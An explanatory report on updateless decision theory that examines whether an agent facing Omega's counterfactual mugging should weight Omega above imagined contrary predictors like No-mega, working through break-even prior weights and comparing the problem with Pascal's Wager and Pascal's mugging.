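# Whether an updateless agent's prior should favour a predictor it has observed

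## The problem: an agent that does not update meets a predictor

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. Most decision theories let an agent revise its beliefs as it learns and then pick the action that looks best given the revised beliefs. Under updateless decision theory, the agent instead picks the plan that looks best from its starting beliefs and keeps to it whatever it sees afterwards. The difference rarely matters in ordinary life, but it matters a great deal when the agent deals with someone who can predict it. It also raises the question of whether an agent that can imagine two predictors with opposite habits, but has met only one, may give that one more weight when it never revises its beliefs in response to what it observes.

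### Prior, conditioning and policy

Before looking outside, a woman gives rain a probability of 30 percent. This figure is part of her prior, the probabilities she gives to possible worlds before the observations in question. She also knows that the morning sky is dark on 80 percent of rainy days and 20 percent of dry ones. When she sees a dark sky, she raises the probability of rain to about 63 percent. Replacing the prior with the probabilities that hold given what she has observed is called conditioning, or updating.

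A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every observation she might make, such as "take the umbrella if the sky is dark and leave it if the sky is clear". She has four possible policies and can rank them all before she opens the curtains. Suppose carrying the umbrella causes her 1 unit of annoyance and a soaking causes 5. The example policy then averages 0.68 units of annoyance, while always carrying the umbrella averages 1, never carrying it averages 1.5, and carrying it only under a clear sky averages 1.82.

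Conditioning leads her to the same behaviour. Under a dark sky, she loses 1 by taking the umbrella and an expected 3.2 by going without. Under a clear sky, she loses 1 by taking it and an expected 0.5 or so by going without. The behaviour is the same because nothing that happens on a clear day depends on what she would have done on a dark one.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) accept that conditioning is usually the best policy. They argue that an agent choosing among policies does better when the two methods differ, because it can always select the policy that mimics conditioning, while an agent that conditions cannot always mimic the best policy. The argument is sound for performance averaged over the prior, but it gives no guarantee for an agent whose prior is badly wrong. Much of the difficulty discussed below comes from the lack of that guarantee.

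### The updateless rule

An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected value under its prior. For each policy it takes every possible world, multiplies the prior weight of that world by the payoff the policy would bring there, and adds up the results. In symbols, it chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ_w P(w) × U(w, π)

where w runs over the possible worlds, P(w) is the prior weight of a world and U(w, π) is the payoff in that world to an agent with policy π. No term in the sum refers to what the agent has actually seen. The observation comes in only at the end, when the agent looks up which action the chosen policy assigns to it.

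Wei Dai set out the first version of the rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, he published it on 13 August 2009 and did not yet use the name "updateless". Dai treats the agent as a program and the possible worlds as further programs that may run it or predict it. When the agent receives an observation, it may ignore a world only if that world never gives it this observation and does not depend on its answer. It does not set the probability of every world without the observation to zero and rescale the rest.

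In Dai's first version, the agent chose a response to the one observation it had received. He later changed this so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once. McAllister writes out both versions in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. In the later one, the agent does the calculation before any input arrives and then only applies the result. McAllister's formula is more general than the sum above because it lets the agent be unsure how a world would unfold under a given policy. Soares and Fallenstein credit the idea of choosing among global policies to the philosopher David Gauthier, who advocated it in 1994, and mention a similar procedure that another philosopher, Christopher Meacham, proposed in 2010.

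### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), published five months before Dai's post, describes the case on which the rule and ordinary conditioning disagree most starkly. Omega, a predictor that the agent knows to be reliable and entirely honest, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Apart from the loss of $100, paying has no effect on what actually happens.

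Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it could not bind itself beforehand, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. It will never see Omega again, so paying cannot help it in future rounds. Nesov also stipulated that the coin would have landed tails in nearly all branches of a quantum multiverse, so the agent cannot justify paying on the grounds that other copies of it are collecting the prize.

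Judged from before the toss, paying is an excellent policy. A payer loses $100 with probability one half and gains $10,000 with probability one half:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

An agent that refuses gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. Dai's post models the same case as a short program, with heads and tails swapped and the agent starting with $100. An agent that pays then ends with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses keeps its $100, so the difference is again $4,950.

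An agent that conditions on tails refuses to pay. Heads now has probability zero, so the $10,000 drops out of the calculation and the agent chooses between losing $100 and losing nothing. The two leading theories in philosophy, causal decision theory (choose the action with the best effects) and evidential decision theory (choose the action that would be the best news), both condition in this way. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that choosing policies instead of actions does not by itself change the outcome. An agent that ranks policies but still takes tails as given will rank every paying policy $100 below its refusing counterpart. To pay, it must also stop conditioning on the observation.

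A conditioning agent does have one way to reach the payer's conclusion, which is to suspect that it is a simulation Omega is running to predict the real agent. Suppose that Omega runs one simulation if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, and that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. An agent that hears "tails" then gives a credence of one half to being the simulation, and paying is again worth $4,950. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far this reasoning extends. It finds that the reasoning can reproduce the best advance policy under certain conditions, but can fail where a small change in the agent's policy abruptly changes the predictor's behaviour. This reasoning does not help an agent that is sure it is the real one, and Nesov's readers have mostly assumed that the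 agent is sure of this.

The same conflict can arise without a superhuman predictor, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) shows with a card game. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob's stakes give him reason to state his true belief. Suppose Alice draws Low. She loses nothing if she shows the card, so an Alice who conditions on her card shows it. But Bob reasons well about Alice, so if she is someone who shows Low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is High, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws High. Her average loss is then 50 cents, while an Alice who never shows a card loses 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice therefore hides the Low card and pays 25 cents, much as the updateless agent pays Omega.

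*Embedded Agency* says this works only if the earlier self whose commitments the agent honours can foresee every situation that might arise. Alice meets this condition because she knows the rules of her game before she draws. An agent facing Omega needs a prior that already includes Omega, and a prior that broad will include other strange beings too.

### The contrary predictor

This report uses "contrary predictor" for an imagined predictor that rewards agents who would refuse Omega. A reader called Caspian introduced one, named No-mega, in the comments below Nesov's post. No-mega is as trustworthy as Omega. It describes the counterfactual mugging to the agent and predicts what the agent would have done if Omega had asked it for $100. It gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have refused and nothing if the agent would have paid. It doesn't ask the agent anything or offer it a choice.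 Other writers call such a predictor Nomega, Upsilon or the anti-mugger.

In Caspian's description, No-mega predicts what the agent would have done *without having met No-mega*, so the agent cannot satisfy both predictors with a more elaborate policy, such as paying Omega except in worlds where No-mega turns up. Both rewards depend on the same action, the one the policy assigns to the observation "Omega asks for $100 and reports tails". If that action is "pay", the agent collects from Omega on heads but gets nothing from No-mega, and if it is "refuse", the agent collects only from No-mega.

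Caspian then imagined a magic box with a number p written on it. When the agent opens the box, No-mega comes out with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. Whether the agent should commit in advance to paying Omega depends on p, and simple arithmetic gives the value at which the answer changes. Outside the thought experiment, the agent isn't told p, so it has to take the relative weight of the two predictors from its prior.

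### The dilemma

One commenter in the thread argued that once Omega appears, the chance that Omega exists is about 1, while the chance that No-mega exists is still close to 0. Another objected that updateless agents "aren't supposed to be updating". On this second commenter's argument, if the agent uses the prior it held before it knew which predictor it would face, Omega's appearance cannot count in Omega's favour. If it uses what it knows now, it also knows that the coin landed tails, so paying only loses money.

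*Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a later forum post that links back to this thread, disputes the defence that Nesov stipulates that Omega inspires complete trust in order to rule out rival predictors. The post argues that Omega can inspire belief only after the agent encounters it, and that the agent is not meant to revise its policy because of the encounter. So either the agent updates, and has no evident reason not to update on the coin as well, or it does not update, and only its original prior counts.

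Three bodies of information are in play, and they lead to different choices.

| What the agent takes as given | Gain from paying rather than refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither Omega's appearance nor the coin | Depends on the prior weights of Omega and the contrary predictor | Open |
| Omega's appearance, but not the coin | $4,950 | Pay |
| Omega's appearance and tails | −$100 | Refuse |

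The familiar verdict in favour of paying comes from selective conditioning, in which the agent updates on Omega's appearance but not on how the coin landed. Explanations of the theory tend to build this into the description of the case. In *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), for instance, the agent's decision affects a heads universe and a tails universe, which have equal weight "by assumption". If those are the only two universes, paying has an expected value of $4,950, and learning that the coin landed tails doesn't change it. But an agent's actual prior, before it had heard of Omega, did not consist of those two universes.

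A popular explanation of updatelessness does not remove the difficulty. In reply to the objection, one commenter said that an updateless agent simply does what its past self would have precommitted to do in its situation. Cooper and colleagues describe this advance, or *ex ante*, standpoint as what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. In Nesov's story the time has to be hypothetical, because the agent learned of Omega, the deal and the coin in one announcement. It never knew about Omega and the deal without also knowing about the toss. We can only construct the past self that would gladly have committed to paying by deleting one fact from what the agent now knows and keeping the others. There may be a good reason to delete only that fact, but this explanation does not provide it.

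### Two senses of "already observed"

Saying that the agent has observed Omega can mean that Omega is standing in front of it now. In that case, the agent receives the evidence for Omega and the evidence for tails together, and if it uses only one, it needs to justify ignoring the other.

It can also mean that the agent has met such predictors before. One commenter in the thread asks the reader to imagine a world where Omega is a known feature of the environment and has long kept promises of this kind. An agent in that world has evidence in Omega's favour that carries no information about the present coin. It could use all of this evidence and still find the policy of paying worth $4,950, at least if its calculation includes no contrary predictor. Nesov's own set-up seems to rely on something similar, since his agent already knows Omega to be honest and presumably learned this somehow.

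Evidence from earlier encounters is therefore much easier to separate from the coin than evidence from the present one. But an agent that has been updateless from the start is not allowed to revise its prior on either a long record or a sudden appearance. The record counts only if the agent observed it before fixing its prior. For example, if the agent adopted the updateless rule after years of watching Omega pay out, those years have already shaped the probabilities it now holds constant. Even then, a good record for Omega does not necessarily count against the contrary predictor, since both might exist and the contrary predictor could have stayed hidden.

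### Steps towards settling a case

To settle a particular case, we first calculate how much prior weight the contrary predictor must have, relative to Omega, before paying becomes the worse policy. We then decide which predictors to include, since anyone can invent a being that rewards any behaviour. Finally, we assign prior weights to those predictors, which the agent must justify on grounds other than having seen one of them.

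Seeing Omega might give an updateless agent some reason to favour that predictor even if every probability stays fixed, because what the agent does on seeing Omega may influence some worlds and not others. If that is not reason enough, the remaining possibilities are that the observation may legitimately enter the prior after all, or that an agent may revise a prior that has served it badly. Either would have to take account of Omega's appearance but not of how the coin landed.

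## Finding the odds at which paying is the better policy

An updateless agent can find the prior weights at which refusing Omega becomes the better policy by listing the worlds where its payoff depends on its answer to Omega, giving each a weight, and comparing the average payoffs of paying and refusing. The calculations in this section are this report's own unless credited to someone else, and they assume each extra dollar is equally valuable to the agent, however many it already has.

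### The worlds in the sum

O is the prior weight of worlds with Omega, and C is the prior weight of worlds with a contrary predictor that pays $10,000. The coin is fair, so each outcome has weight O/2.

| World | Prior weight | Payoff to a payer | Payoff to a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | O/2 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | O/2 | −$100 | $0 |
| Contrary predictor | C | $0 | $10,000 |

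Multiplying each payoff by its weight and adding the results gives 4,950 × O for paying and 10,000 × C for refusing. Paying is therefore better when C is less than 0.495 × O.

Almost all the worlds in a realistic prior contain neither predictor. Those worlds give payers and refusers the same payoff, so they don't affect the comparison. A world that contains both predictors counts towards both O and C. Suppose the agent gives Omega a weight of one in a million and the contrary predictor one in four million. Paying is then worth about half a cent and refusing about a quarter of a cent. The agent should pay even though these amounts are tiny, and the two-to-one ratio stays the same if both weights are a thousand times larger.

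### The magic box

Caspian's magic box is the same problem with the rest of the world removed. The contrary predictor comes out of the box with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, so paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing 10,000p. The two are equal when 4,950 = 14,950p, which gives p ≈ 0.331.

| p | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $4,455 | $1,000 | Pay |
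| 0.25 | $3,712.50 | $2,500 | Pay |
| 0.40 | $2,970 | $4,000 | Refuse |
| 0.50 | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |

A commenter in the *Counterfactual Mugging* thread worked through the box and got a slightly different limit. The commenter listed the four possible policies for giving or not giving money to each predictor, then discarded the two that pointlessly give money to No-mega, which leaves the same two policies as above. But the commenter scored Omega's prize as 10 and the agent's payment as 1, which makes the payment $1,000 if the prize is $10,000 and gives a limit of 9/29, or about 0.310. Scoring the payment as 0.1 restores the limit of 0.331. The error matters only for boxes with a p between the two limits, where the commenter's version wrongly favours refusing.

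The limit is well below one half because Omega pays out only on heads, while the contrary predictor rewards every refuser it meets. In the thread below *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, one commenter says that an agent with a broad prior would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. With these rewards, muggers would have to be slightly more than twice as likely. Another reply in that thread notes that the two probabilities are not the only relevant quantities, and the payoffs are what is missing. If the contrary predictor also tossed a fair coin and rewarded refusers only on heads, refusing would be worth 5,000p and the limit would rise to about 0.497. Omega would then need to be only slightly more probable than the contrary predictor for the agent to pay.

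### A case with equal weights

In November 2020, the LessWrong user winwonce applied the same reasoning in the post *UDT might not pay a Counterfactual Mugger* (UDT is short for updateless decision theory). The post's prior gives Omega and the contrary predictor equal weight before the agent has heard of either.

| Scenario | Probability | Payoff if the agent commits to paying | Payoff if it does not |
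|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Contrary predictor | 0.50 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

These figures agree with the formula. With p at 0.5, paying is worth 4,950 × 0.5 = $2,475 and refusing is worth 10,000 × 0.5 = $5,000. The first version of the table had the wrong averages, which winwonce corrected after Nesov pointed them out.

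The argument depends on a single decision affecting the payoff in all three worlds, a point winwonce repeats in *All of winwonce's Comments + Replies*. The conclusion follows if the worlds have equal weights, but those weights are an assumption. The post's author concedes that Omega seems more likely to exist than the contrary predictor, but could not find a formal reason why. This matters because the prior would not have to change much for the same table to favour paying. The contrary predictor's share would only have to fall from one half to just under one third.

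### Larger promised rewards

Nothing fixes the contrary predictor's reward at $10,000. If it pays R dollars, refusing is worth R × C, and paying is better only when

C/O < 4,950/R

In the magic box, this corresponds to a p below 4,950/(4,950 + R).

| Reward for refusers (R) | Paying wins if C/O is below | Limit on p in the magic box |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.99 | 0.497 |
| $10,000 | 0.495 | 0.331 |
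| $100,000 | 0.0495 | 0.047 |
| $1 million | 0.00495 | 0.0049 |
| $1 billion | 0.00000495 | 0.00000495 |

A hundredfold increase in the reward offsets a hundredfold decrease in the weight, and the same is true of Omega's prize. If Omega offers G dollars on heads, the 4,950 in the formula becomes (G − 100)/2. When both predictors offer a million dollars, the limit on C/O therefore returns to almost exactly one half.

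Baumann (2009) describes a game in which a player may keep something worth 1 unit or give it up for a promised reward. The player first names the probability that the promise is genuine, say 1 in n, and the opponent then names the reward. Because the opponent goes second, they can always win by naming a reward above n units, which makes giving up the better choice for a player who maximises expected utility. Similarly, if an agent settles on a weight for the contrary predictor of one millionth of Omega's before considering how much the predictor pays, a reward above $4.95 billion makes refusing the better policy.

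A prior can avoid this by giving less weight to predictors that offer larger rewards. Suppose C/O is 1,000/R, so that a predictor offering $10,000 has a tenth of Omega's weight and one offering $1 million has a thousandth. Refusing to pay in order to get either reward is then worth 1,000 × O, well below the 4,950 × O from paying, and the same is true for any single reward, however large.

But the agent never gets an actual offer from a contrary predictor, so it has to consider every version its prior contains and add up their contributions. Five versions with five different rewards, each weighted by this rule, make refusing worth 5,000 × O, which is more than paying is worth. The weights therefore have to fall faster than the rewards grow, and fast enough to keep the total small, or the agent has to put a ceiling on how much any reward can be worth to it. A ceiling helps only if the weights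 are also small. With a ceiling of $1 million, for example, the agent still refuses if the contrary predictors at that ceiling have a combined weight of more than about half a percent of Omega's.

### How much the answer depends on the prior

One commenter on winwonce's post agreed with its main point and concluded more broadly that updateless agents are hugely sensitive to the prior, much more so than agents following causal or evidential decision theory. Someone objected in a reply that causal and evidential agents depend on a prior too, and attributed the difference to people having more practice writing priors for them that stay within the situation under study.

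The magic box example supports the commenter. If p is 0.30, paying is worth $3,465 and refusing $3,000, so the updateless agent pays. If p is 0.36, paying is worth $3,168 and refusing $3,600, so it refuses. A conditioning agent that meets Omega after tails refuses in both cases. Its prior for the two predictors doesn't affect this as long as p is below 1, because Omega's appearance has ruled out the other result of opening the box and the coin has ruled out the prize.

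The weather example from the start of the report supports the reply, because it shows that what someone does after conditioning on evidence can still depend on her prior. The woman there initially gave rain a 30 percent chance and took her umbrella when she saw a dark sky. If she had started at 5 percent, the same sky would have raised her estimate only to about 17 percent. Her expected annoyance from going without the umbrella would then be 0.87 units, less than the 1 unit from carrying it, so she would leave it at home.

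Further evidence can remove this dependence. A second, independent sign of rain, as informative as the dark sky, would raise the estimate of the woman who started at 5 percent to about 46 percent, and she would then take her umbrella like the other woman. An updateless woman who followed the best policy for both signs would do the same, because nothing on a dry day depends on what she would have done on a wet one. In the magic box, an updateless agent with a p of 0.36 refuses to pay however convincingly Omega proves its identity, because the proof doesn't change the weight of the other result. The commenter is therefore right about cases where a payoff in one world depends on what the agent would do in another, but in ordinary cases the two kinds of agent depend on the prior equally.

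Conditioning doesn't always protect an agent either. In the discussion of *in defense of open minded udt*, an essay about how updateless agents might learn, one participant imagines a conditioning agent that gives high prior probability to a god who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples. The agent avoids apples all its life. Suppose a lifetime of apples is worth 10 units and the reward is worth a million. The agent abstains if it gives the god a probability above 1 in 100,000, and ordinary experience won't lower that probability because the god never does anything observable.

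The essay's author replied that UDT "has it significantly worse", partly because it faces its own problem as well as this one. This is correct for the two examples here. A conditioning agent that meets Omega rules out the possibility that the contrary predictor came out of the box instead, so it has only the god to consider, while an updateless agent has to consider both.

The commenter on winwonce's post added that the less likely a decision problem is under the prior, the more likely it is that something else in the prior favours the opposite policy. Refusing becomes better once the contrary predictor's weight exceeds 0.495 times Omega's. If Omega has a prior weight of one tenth, the contrary predictor needs a weight of about one twentieth. If Omega has a weight of one in a million, about one in two million is enough, and a broad prior may contain many strange possibilities of that size.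 The effect depends on those possibilities not becoming rarer at the same rate as Omega does.

### Common mistakes in the calculation

The easiest mistake is to omit a world that the answer affects. One commenter in Nesov's thread argued that "I see Omega" should be much more probable than "I see Omega, and also Nomega is watching", so the decision should depend mostly on Omega. This comparison omits the worlds where the contrary predictor exists and Omega never appears. Suppose worlds with Omega have a total weight of 0.10, including 0.001 for worlds that contain both predictors, and worlds with only the contrary predictor have a weight of 0.20. Omega without a rival is then about a hundred times as probable as Omega with one, as the commenter supposed. But paying is worth $495 and refusing $2,010, so the agent should refuse. Another participant admitted assuming that a response to Omega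 matters only in worlds where Omega exists. It also matters in worlds without Omega if someone there predicts it.

An agent can also wrongly count worlds that its answer does not affect. A contrary predictor belongs in the sum only if its reward depends on what the agent would do when Omega asks. The user interstice, replying to winwonce, distinguishes worlds where such a being exists from worlds where it also reasons about the agent's behaviour towards Omega. If Omega and the contrary predictor each have a weight of 0.5, but the contrary predictor reasons about that behaviour in only a tenth of its worlds, then C is 0.05 rather than 0.5. Refusing is then worth $500 rather than $5,000, and paying is the better policy because it is worth $2,475.

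The wording of the prediction matters for the same reason. If Caspian's No-mega predicted what the agent would do *after* meeting it, the agent could plan to refuse Omega if it had met No-mega and pay otherwise. With p at 0.5, this policy earns an expected $2,475 from Omega and $5,000 from No-mega, so the agent no longer has to choose between them.

The third mistake is to condition on only one of the two facts the agent has observed. Under winwonce's full prior, refusing is better by $2,525. If the agent drops the contrary predictor but keeps heads, paying is better by the familiar $4,950. If it drops heads but keeps the contrary predictor, refusing is better by $6,700. The agent can therefore reach either verdict by choosing which fact to condition on.

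## Deciding whether contrary predictors can be left out

The usual argument that an updateless agent pays Omega relies on a calculation that leaves out contrary predictors. Some defend the omission by saying that a thought experiment stipulates which worlds to consider. Others argue that contrary predictors and predictors that reward payers cancel out. Philosophers have debated a similar omission since the eighteenth century in Pascal's argument for believing in God, which considers only one god.

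### Fixing the worlds by stipulation

Nesov objected that winwonce's argument, which gave Omega and the contrary predictor equal weight, "proves too much", because adding the right predictors to a problem can make an agent that cares about other possible worlds do anything. He suggested one that pays $50,000 to agents who commit to paying Omega, which would reverse winwonce's conclusion, and others that reward cooperating, or defecting, in the prisoner's dilemma. Such additions would undermine every standard thought experiment, so he thought it reasonable to disallow them.

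In June 2010, a participant in a LessWrong open thread noticed the same thing about Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor offers a clear box holding $1,000 and a closed box, which contains $1 million only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. An updateless agent takes only the closed box and ends up $999,000 better off than an agent that takes both. But if its prior also includes a being that pays $10 million to anyone who would take both boxes, and that being has more than about a tenth of the predictor's weight, taking both is the better policy.

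Stipulation is a sensible response if the aim is to compare decision theories. One commenter in a later discussion described thought experiments as tests of particular features of a theory, not natural questions. If a realistic prior turned out to favour contrary predictors, they would change the thought experiment and keep the lesson. A reply to winwonce made a similar point with two analogies. People who analyse an experiment do not allow for a refrigerator falling from the sky onto the apparatus, or for a funding agency refusing to pay for the experiment because it expects a politically awkward result. The funding agency is the closer analogy because it responds to what would happen in the laboratory without ever entering it. The reply conceded that both things could happen in reality.

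That concession limits what stipulation can achieve. Nobody has stipulated which worlds are possible for an agent with a broad prior, and the agent still needs a policy for encountering Omega.

### Choosing a policy before the case is known

In reply to Nesov, winwonce argued that the agent must choose its policy before it knows which thought experiment it is in. It can't wait for Omega to appear, because by then it also knows that the coin landed tails. Committing to pay is therefore a bet that beings like Omega are more likely than beings with the opposite habits. Winwonce said that in most problems we can ignore what some random god might do. Here, committing means betting on such a god, so winwonce concluded that the agent should ignore that god and not commit.

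Nesov accepted the point about timing but rejected the conclusion. He argued that an agent that maximises expected value gives no special status to leaving things as they are. Not committing is also a policy, and if arbitrary predictors make the value of committing arbitrary, they do the same to the value of not committing. He proposed redefining the case so that people could work with it, by calculating only with what the thought experiment contains, regardless of what its original wording had ruled out.

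This still means deleting only the coin from what the agent knows, and Nesov conceded that there was "no reason" in principle to single it out. An updateless agent tries to set aside everything it knows and commit to a plan for all eventualities. But deleting only the coin leaves a problem the agent can solve, so Nesov thought an agent that noticed this would commit to paying. It should likewise commit to refusing when it knows that a contrary predictor is at work, but only then.

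Caspian's No-mega predicts what the agent would do without having met No-mega, and under Nesov's plan the agent would pay. The plan therefore earns exactly as much as paying unconditionally, and it beats refusing only if the contrary predictor's weight is below 0.495 times Omega's. It would be a good plan if contrary predictors rewarded only agents who knew about them. Nesov is right that the agent needs a problem it can solve, but the solution to an easier problem may not be the best policy under the full prior.

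Participants in the June 2010 discussion also considered whether evidence could replace the stipulation. One had suggested that an agent whose observations led it to believe the terms of the thought experiment could treat those terms as stipulated. Another tested the idea with two scenarios. In the first, Omega appears, proves that a contrary predictor named Upsilon does not exist, and asks for money. In the second, Upsilon appears, proves that Omega does not exist, and rewards the agent only if it would have refused in Omega's scenario. An agent that would pay in the first scenario because it finds Omega's proof convincing gets no reward in the second.

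The answer was that Omega would have to prove that Upsilon *could not* exist, meaning that it appears in none of the possible worlds, or in too few to matter. Proving that Upsilon is absent from the actual world isn't enough, just as the coin landing tails doesn't make the heads world irrelevant. Omega would therefore have to prove that the agent's prior had given Upsilon little weight all along, which the questioner called "a very tall order".

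### Pairing each predictor with its opposite

Nesov later told winwonce that the stipulation was not strictly needed. Unspecified contrary predictors could have any incentives, so their effects would almost certainly cancel out. A participant in the 2010 discussion had already worked out a more exact version of this argument.

The participant considered every predictor that treats agents who would pay Omega differently from agents who would refuse. Each has a dual, which swaps the two treatments. No-mega's dual, which another participant named Yes-mega, gives $10,000 to agents who would pay Omega and nothing to those who would refuse. If the prior gives No-mega and Yes-mega equal weight, an agent that decides to pay gains as much from Yes-mega as it loses from No-mega, so the pair does not affect the comparison between paying and refusing.

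Omega also has a dual, which would cancel Omega's effect if it had equal weight. The participant argued that Omega avoids this cancellation because it explains its rules and follows them. Its dual would have to lie, giving the same explanation and claiming to be Omega but then rewarding refusers when the coin landed heads. Since the problem describes Omega as trustworthy, the participant gave the lying version negligible weight.

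Here is a small example with the usual payoffs, in which the lying version has a tenth of Omega's weight.

| Predictor | Prior weight (per million) | Gain from paying rather than refusing | Weight × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | 10 | $4,950 | 49,500 |
| Omega's lying dual | 1 | −$5,050 | −5,050 |
| No-mega | 20 | −$10,000 | −200,000 |
| Yes-mega | 20 | $10,000 | 200,000 |
| Total | | | 44,450 |

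The lying dual makes paying worse by $5,050, because a payer loses $100 on tails while a refuser collects $10,000 on heads. Dividing the total by a million gives paying an advantage of about 4.4 cents. If the agent left out Yes-mega, refusing would be better by about 16 cents, so the result depends on whether the agent includes both members of the pair.

### Honest predictors and lying ones

Someone in the discussion objected that the pairs would not match if the agent gave honest predictors more weight than lying ones. For example, Caspian's No-mega honestly tells the agent how it decides whom to reward. Its dual says the same thing but swaps the payments, so it is lying. If liars are a tenth as common as honest predictors, the dual has a weight of 2 per million and offsets only a tenth of No-mega's effect. By this reasoning, No-mega's effect does not cancel out, for the same reason that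 Omega's does not.

The defender responded by redefining the dual so that it also changes its claims to fit its behaviour. No-mega's dual is now an honest Yes-mega, as in the table. Omega's dual honestly announces that it rewards agents who would refuse *its own* request for money. This dual doesn't affect how the agent should answer Omega, because the agent can plan to refuse the dual and pay Omega.

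But this definition relies on Omega saying "if I had approached you". If Omega referred to itself by name, its honest dual would reward agents who refused Omega, and the two would cancel out. The defender foresaw this and promised a third definition to deal with it. The objector complained that duals were introduced to have the opposite attitude to agents who would pay Omega, and a dual that ignores Omega does not have it. The objector no longer saw a proof of anything and suggested moving to email.

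Whether the agent pays shouldn't depend on whether Omega uses a name or a pronoun. We can avoid this dependence on wording by grouping predictors according to how their payments depend on the agent's answer to Omega. The argument then works only if the prior gives an honest Omega more weight than a liar who makes the same speech, and if the other predictors reward payers and refusers equally overall.

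The defender trusted Omega on the grounds that a being that looks and talks like Omega is most probably Omega. The agent makes that judgement after meeting the being. An updateless agent's preference for honest predictors must already be in its prior, and describing Omega as trustworthy in the story does not put it there.

### Small differences and large rewards

Paying may still be the agent's best policy even if No-mega and Yes-mega don't have exactly equal weights. In the table, Yes-mega's weight could fall from 20 to about 15.6 per million before refusing became the better policy. But if No-mega and Yes-mega each paid $1 billion, a shortfall of about two parts in a million in Yes-mega's weight would make refusing better. The defender admitted being uneasy about this, and could not prove that tiny probabilities would not dominate the calculation once the symmetry broke, especially with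 high stakes. A rule rewarding payers and a rule rewarding refusers plausibly have similar weights, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that they match to within two parts in a million.

Exact equality may not be enough either if the prior contains infinitely many pairs. Suppose the rewards grow as fast as the weights shrink, so that every predictor contributes 1,000 × O either for or against paying. The contributions sum to zero if the agent adds them in pairs. But if it adds two predictors that reward payers for each one that rewards refusers, the total grows without limit, even though both orders eventually include every predictor. The agent therefore still needs rapidly shrinking weights or a ceiling on rewards.

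The same vulnerability to enormous promises appears in Pascal's mugging, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2009. The mugger gets money from an agent by promising a reward large enough to outweigh the agent's doubts, as the opponent does in Baumann's game.

Treating very small probabilities as zero would exclude the contrary predictor, but it would also exclude Omega if Omega's prior weight were just as small. The rule also makes the agent easy to exploit. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a hypothetical friend who treats any probability of 1 in 20 or less as zero and is offered a game with a twenty-sided die. He wins a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and owes an enormous sum on 20. He accepts because he treats the chance of rolling a 20 as zero.

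Robin Hanson, an economist, suggested instead that an agent should doubt a promise or threat more as the number of people it would affect grows. This blocks the mugging, but *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that if the chance of affecting X people is only 1 in X, humanity should start out nearly certain that it can do nothing about global warming, since billions or trillions of future people would benefit. A prior that protects the agent from extravagant contrary predictors in this way may therefore make it too pessimistic about ordinary large-scale problems.

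### The many-gods objection

As winwonce noticed, the counterfactual mugging starts to look a lot like Pascal's Wager once we consider contrary predictors. Pascal argued that if God exists, those who wager for God gain an infinite reward. Any positive probability that God exists then gives wagering for God an infinite expected value. Wagering against God has only a finite value, so a rational person should wager for God.

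The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, by Alan Hájek, sets out the many-gods objection, the best-known reply to the wager. Pascal compares a world with the Catholic God to a world without that God, but the second possibility includes worlds with other gods, which are as easy to invent as contrary predictors. Diderot wrote in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". J. L. Mackie added Anabaptists, Mormons and worshippers of Kali and Odin. James Cargile observed that for every real number there could be a god who likes contemplating that number more than anything else.

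Critics of Pascal's Wager say it "proves too much", because the same reasoning would require belief in several incompatible gods. Nesov uses the phrase against the person who adds rival predictors. Both observe that adding beings can yield any conclusion, but the critics infer that Pascal's argument was incomplete, while Nesov infers that we should not add the beings. For an agent with a broad prior, the critics' conclusion is right, because rival predictors are possible whether or not the problem's description includes them.

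The contrary predictor most closely resembles Michael Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions this god, and adds that a rival must offer an infinite reward to threaten Pascal's argument, since an infinite reward outweighs any finite one. The rewards in the mugging are finite, so a contrary predictor with a smaller prize still counts in proportion to its weight and its prize.

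Infinite rewards cause another difficulty that the mugging avoids. The notes describe a hypothetical supreme pleasure machine that gives an infinite reward whatever people believe. Believing and not believing then both have infinite expected value, so Pascal's comparison fails. A predictor that gave everyone $10,000 would add the same amount to the value of paying and of refusing, so the difference between them would not change.

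Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, rejects an ambitious version of the many-gods objection but defends a modest one, on which we have no reason to think that belief raises the chance of salvation. The modest version does not require rival gods to balance Pascal's exactly. A similarly modest critic of paying Omega could say that we have no reason to think a commitment to pay raises the agent's expected reward. The defender of paying would then have to show that the prior favours Omega, but the critic would not have established that refusing is better.

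### Attested gods and invented ones

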